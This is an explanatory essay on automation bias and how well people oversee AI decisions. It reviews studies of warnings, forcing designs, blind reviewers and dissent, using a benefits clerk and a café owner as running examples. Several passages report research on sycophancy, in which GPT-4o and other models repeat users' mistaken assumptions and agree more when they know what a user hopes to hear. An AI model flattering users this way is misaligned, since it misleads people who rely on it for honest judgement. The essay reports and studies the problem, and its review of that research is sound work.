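*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the central difficulty in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people to do the parts that are too hard to automate, including taking over when the system fails. But hardly anyone can watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens, and operators who rarely do the job get worse at it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need human help least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

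The clerk whose system is right 99% of the time is in this position. She has to find about two errors among 200 decisions, and on some days there will be none.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests people can't do well. Green thinks such rules can also make matters worse, because they let a government agency adopt a flawed system and tell critics that a human has the last word. Green would require an agency to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before it relies on them to do so.

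In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), M. C. Elish argues that people who work with automated systems can absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public attention settled on the mistakes of the operators or pilots, who had been trying to make sense of confusing information from the machines.

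The conditions that Sterz and colleagues propose help to explain why such blame is unfair. They argue that the first three (causal power, epistemic access and self-control) are also what it takes to be morally responsible. The clerk has no time to open 155 of her 200 files, so she can hardly be responsible for the errors in them, even though her name is on every file. Responsibility seems to lie with whoever decided that one person could do the job.

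Despite these criticisms, human review sometimes works, and Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people caught a system's errors. One comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), in which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in the United States. A fault had caused its risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The errors arose naturally in real work, and the staff had information of their own to compare with the score. The clerk would get such information only by opening the file.

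### What accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human review could accept all the calculations and still want a person to decide. They could argue that review also serves accountability, dignity and people's ability to contest decisions, which tests of accuracy don't measure.

In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI scientists that certain decisions must never be delegated (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita (30 ottobre 2026)*, 2026). He said that putting somebody's name on a list of suspects or into a border control database risks reducing that person to a piece of data. Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, he said, must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight" (English version in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*). He also called for institutions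 that would let people examine and challenge decisions about how AI is developed and used, with remedies for those it harms.

The Pope's standard is demanding because it requires oversight to be informed as well as human. An officer who approves names for a list as fast as the clerk supplies them would not meet it.

Accountability means somebody has to explain and justify a decision. A system can produce reasons, but it can't lose its job or sincerely apologise to a family. This is a good reason to make a person responsible, but not necessarily to have that person approve each case. The official who chose the system, set the workload and saw the error rates may have more to answer for than the clerk. If only the clerk has to answer, the council has made the clerk one of Elish's crumple zones, taking the blame for a system that someone else chose.

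Contestability means that a person can challenge a decision and have someone reconsider it. The case for human review is stronger here, and accuracy may even improve. Someone who has lost her housing benefit often knows something that the system didn't, for example that the payslip in her file is her brother's. Suppose that 15 of the clerk's 200 applicants appeal, and the AI was wrong about nine of them. If an official corrects half of those nine errors, the appeals do more harm than good only if she also reverses more than three-quarters of the six correct decisions. But nobody appeals against a payment they shouldn't have received, and some people who were wrongly refused won't know how to appeal.

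The hardest argument to weigh is that dignity entitles people to a decision by someone who can understand what it means to them, at least when their freedom or their home is at stake. The opposing argument is that people are also owed the right decision. If review lowered the benefit system's accuracy from 99% to 97%, four more applicants a day would get the wrong result, and they might not feel they had been treated with dignity. Patients with a rare disease would probably choose the more accurate diagnosis. A defendant facing prison, though, might reasonably want a judge even if a machine made fewer mistakes, because a trial is partly a chance to be heard.

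A quick approval gives the people affected no hearing and does little to make the decision accurate. A family that loses its housing benefit might gain a good deal from half an hour with an official who can read the tenancy agreement, listen to an explanation and reverse the decision, but it gains nothing from a clerk who spent two minutes on its claim and never opened the file.

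## Ways to keep people thinking for themselves

A council could help its clerk by giving her fewer files and more time for each. The café owner has only one plan to check and enough time to check it, so she needs a different kind of help. Researchers have tried warning people about AI, training them, changing what appears on the screen and when, and changing the AI itself. Organisations can also change who reviews a decision. Several of these remedies have helped in at least one experiment, but the effects are mostly modest, and many of the remedies take time or annoy users.

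### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is a written warning. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to play doctors and classify made-up tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. An AI suggested a label for each sample. It was wrong on one in six, always the same kind of sample, with cells split 60 to 40. After 60 samples, participants classified 25 more without the AI.

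The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong, in the first experiment (175 students) and the third (243 people recruited online).

| Experiment and group | With the AI on | With the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| First, told that 20% of the advice was wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First, told that 80% of the advice was correct | 20% | 13% |
| First, told nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
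| Third, general warning that AI can be wrong | 32% | 15% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third, general warning but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment suggests that telling people how often an AI is wrong works better than telling them how often it is right, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. Only the group told the AI was "20% wrong" did clearly better than people told nothing, and only in the second half of the samples with the AI on. People told nothing estimated the AI's error rate most accurately afterwards, yet they followed its bad advice most often. They seem to have known roughly how often it was wrong but failed to check the right samples.

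In a second experiment, the general warning cut these errors from about 30% to 17% while the AI was on. In the third, it made almost no difference until the AI was turned off, and even then warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI, which is the evidence for a lasting benefit.

A warning takes almost no effort to add, and in the first experiment it didn't make people reject more of the good advice. But participants in that experiment could check each label by looking at the sample, and the café owner can't check a sales forecast that way.

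Training takes longer and aims to change how people question an AI. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested such training with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by their value in imaginary survival situations, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, and then submitted a final version. They did this twice before the training and twice after it. Everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. Half then learned general tips for writing clear requests, while the others learned to leave out their own assumptions and ask for criticism and evidence.

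Compared with general tips, training in critical questions cut by about three-quarters the odds that GPT-4o would repeat a user's wrong item at the same rank. But GPT-4o still carried over users' wrong items about as often as before, and the final rankings were not significantly more accurate. The study had so few people that it could have missed a modest improvement.

Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that some of this copying happens because language models tend to reuse whatever is already in a conversation, and has little to do with pleasing the user. If so, a user who has typed a mistaken assumption can't fully undo its effect by asking better questions afterwards.

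### Answering before the AI does

Other remedies change the interface so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Researchers call these designs cognitive forcing functions. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a required pause before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "forcing" designs, meant to make people think before accepting AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The ordinary designs showed its advice and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs made people either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

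| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but people without AI still did far better on meals where the AI was wrong. The designs also didn't improve results overall. A rough calculation from the table suggests this is because losses on good advice offset most of the gains on bad advice. When the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once and 67% of the time with a forcing design.

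Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to like and trust a design less when they had done better on the cases the AI got wrong. Buçinca and colleagues see this as a trade-off between how well a design works and how readily people accept it. The extra effort is probably part of the reason, but people who catch an AI's mistakes also have good reason to trust it less.

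The benefit may also depend on whether people enjoy hard thinking. Those who did gained more from forcing on the strictest measure, which also required them to choose the best replacement. But people who didn't enjoy hard thinking gained almost as much on finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

Later results are mixed. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. When people had to request the advice, they did so for about a quarter of the pairs, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. In another experiment, the advice appeared only if it contradicted an answer the person had already given. People followed it less often, but their overall performance was again no different. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373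 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

People who answer before seeing an AI's feedback can still abandon a right answer afterwards. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points (9.6 among students), while right feedback raised it by 13.4.

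Answering before seeing the AI's analysis helps little if the AI is much better than the person. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them on difficult cases. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% in the end if they answered before seeing its analysis, and 85% if they could use it from the start. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who had the AI from the start scored about 9 points higher than those who answered first. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether answering first would have protected the doctors from bad advice.

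### When there is enough time

The café owner's task is more like reading several documents and drawing a conclusion from them than like labelling images. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) tested 393 people on a task of this kind. Participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated, in exchange for an end to lawsuits. They had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay. Essays earned points for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors.

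| When participants had GPT-4o | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People who had 10 minutes did best if they had the AI from the start, but among those who had 30 minutes, the people who started without it did better. The differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not statistically significant, but the overall reversal was clear.

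Among people given 30 minutes, those who got the AI at the end scored no higher than those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Their numbers of arguments for and against the offer differed by an average of 3.4, compared with 4.4 for people without AI. Eight people who had written only arguments against the offer added about two in favour during the last ten minutes, and the AI's replies contained those arguments too. So an AI can be a useful critic of a view someone has already worked out.

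### Better questions and easier corrections

An interface can also ask people questions about an AI's work before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some participants first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some were asked no questions.

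People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than people who answered "what if" questions, but not significantly less often than people with no questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the questions about assumptions appeared to make people's feedback less accurate. Users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Choosing between such designs by asking people which they prefer would be unwise, as would relying heavily on either yet.

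Making people put in more effort doesn't always reduce their overreliance on AI further. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people had to find the shortest path through a network or correct spelling and grammar. A partial explanation of the AI's suggestion reduced overreliance, but a full explanation reduced it more. Both tasks are fairly easy to check with the full explanation on the screen. *AI Watchdog* cites five other experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task.

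The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A clerk who has to write a report for every override has the same reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

### Warnings from other AI models

Qazi and colleagues report a more promising result in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation and a red, amber or green signal. The rating and signal were both based on the average judgement of three models from other families. These physicians scored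 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the other half, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

The signal directs attention to particular cases, which a general warning can't do. A physician who sees a red signal has a reason to read that recommendation closely, and can spend less time on the others. But the physicians got the accuracy figure and the signals together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed.

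This remedy also replaces trust in one AI with trust in several. The researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In Litvak's test, AI reviewers missed some of the same problems, which suggests that models are more likely to share errors that arise naturally. If all the models make the same mistake about a patient, the signal will be green, and the physician may check less carefully than she would without it. The system also has to run three more models for every case, although that is probably cheap compared with a physician's time.

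### Changing how the assistant behaves

Developers could build assistants that ask what the other person in a quarrel would say, decline to give a verdict, or suggest talking to someone who knows the user. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to testing the effect of withholding a verdict. In it, the neutral AI did slightly better than the agreeable one at preserving people's preference for asking friends and family. But many people prefer an agreeable AI, so a developer who made neutrality the default might lose users.

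None of the experiments on quarrels isolated the effect of asking for the other side's view or measured whether people followed an assistant's suggestion to talk to someone else. An assistant can easily add such a suggestion to a reply, but it does no good if the café owner feels she has discussed the plan enough and doesn't talk to anyone else.

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose that several AI models should openly disagree and leave the user to decide. They expect the conflict to make people think harder, but warn that models that are too similar will only appear to debate. The proposal is reasonable, but they have not tested it, and a user faced with two fluent arguments could just pick the one she already agreed with.

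Instructions to a model may also fail. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer. But doctors who answered first pasted the case and their answers into the same message, and the transcripts suggested that those answers still influenced the AI's analysis. It would be safer to give the AI the doctor's opinion only after it has analysed the case.

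### Objectors and blind reviewers

An organisation can require a human objection before it goes ahead with a plan. Experiments by Nemeth and by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest choosing somebody who already doubts the plan rather than assigning the role to whoever is free. An AI can add to the list of objections, but a colleague who believes one of them can keep pressing it. The experiments studied groups without AI, so it is an inference that a human objector would also correct people who rely on an assistant. Requiring an objection makes the meeting longer and may cause some bad feeling.

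A reviewer who has not seen the AI's recommendation can offer independent evidence. If a clerk and her supervisor both read the recommendation first, they may agree only because both started from it. A blind reviewer has to read the file and reach a decision, which takes much longer than approving the AI's recommendation.

Suppose a colleague decides ten of the clerk's 200 cases a day without seeing the AI's recommendation. At ten minutes a file, this takes 100 minutes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, those ten files will contain an error only about every other day, so the check will catch few of the ten errors the system makes daily. But after 20 working days, the colleague will have read 200 files and may have found around ten errors. The council could then roughly estimate how accurate the system is and how many of its errors the clerk had noticed.

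*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for social science in which researchers make key decisions before they see the resulting estimates, so they can't choose a method because they like the answer. The paper argues that this reduces failures in AI-assisted research, but it includes no observations of how the researchers made their decisions.

Patients may also value independent judgement. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about imaginary consultations were wary of doctors who used AI for diagnosis, but not when the doctor formed an opinion before looking at the AI's. This suggests that patients would accept the practice, but it doesn't show that the practice makes diagnoses more accurate.

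### What the café owner could do before Friday

*Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests similar safeguards for clinicians, including a neutral first question and a record of the clinician's own judgement, but presents them as ideas to test. For the café owner, they might become four steps:

1. She writes down her view and its weakest point before she opens the assistant. For example, she expects the new shop to match the first within six months, and she is least sure that it will attract regulars without her behind the counter. Researchers have tested answering first, and it seems most useful when people have plenty of time, as she does. The benefit of naming the weakest point is an inference, since the closest test, by Ghosh and colleagues, gave unclear results.

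2. She starts a new conversation, with the assistant's memory off, and asks how long the new shop is likely to take to match the first. She gives it the lease and the first shop's monthly sales, but not her forecast or her hopes. Tests on AI models support this step, because models agree more when they know what a user wants to hear. Nobody in those tests had to make a decision like hers, so it is an inference that she would decide better.

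3. She asks what evidence would show that six months is too optimistic, and then looks for it herself. Her accounts will show how slowly the first shop grew, and she can count the people who walk past the new one on a wet Tuesday. This step is mostly an inference. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, examples chosen to contradict a player's guess helped less than random ones, so she should also ask how second cafés usually do, including those that closed.

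4. She takes the plan to someone who is free to say no, such as her former partner, and asks for his opinion before she tells him the assistant's. The experiments on sincere dissent support this step. Keeping the assistant's opinion from him at first is an inference from the evidence that people give too much weight to advice they have already seen.

Nobody has tested the four steps together. They would take her perhaps two evenings, which is too much for choosing a milk supplier but not for a lease that puts her savings at risk. If her partner also thinks the regulars came because of her, she can ask the landlord for a break clause or put off signing until the manager has run the first shop without her for a month.
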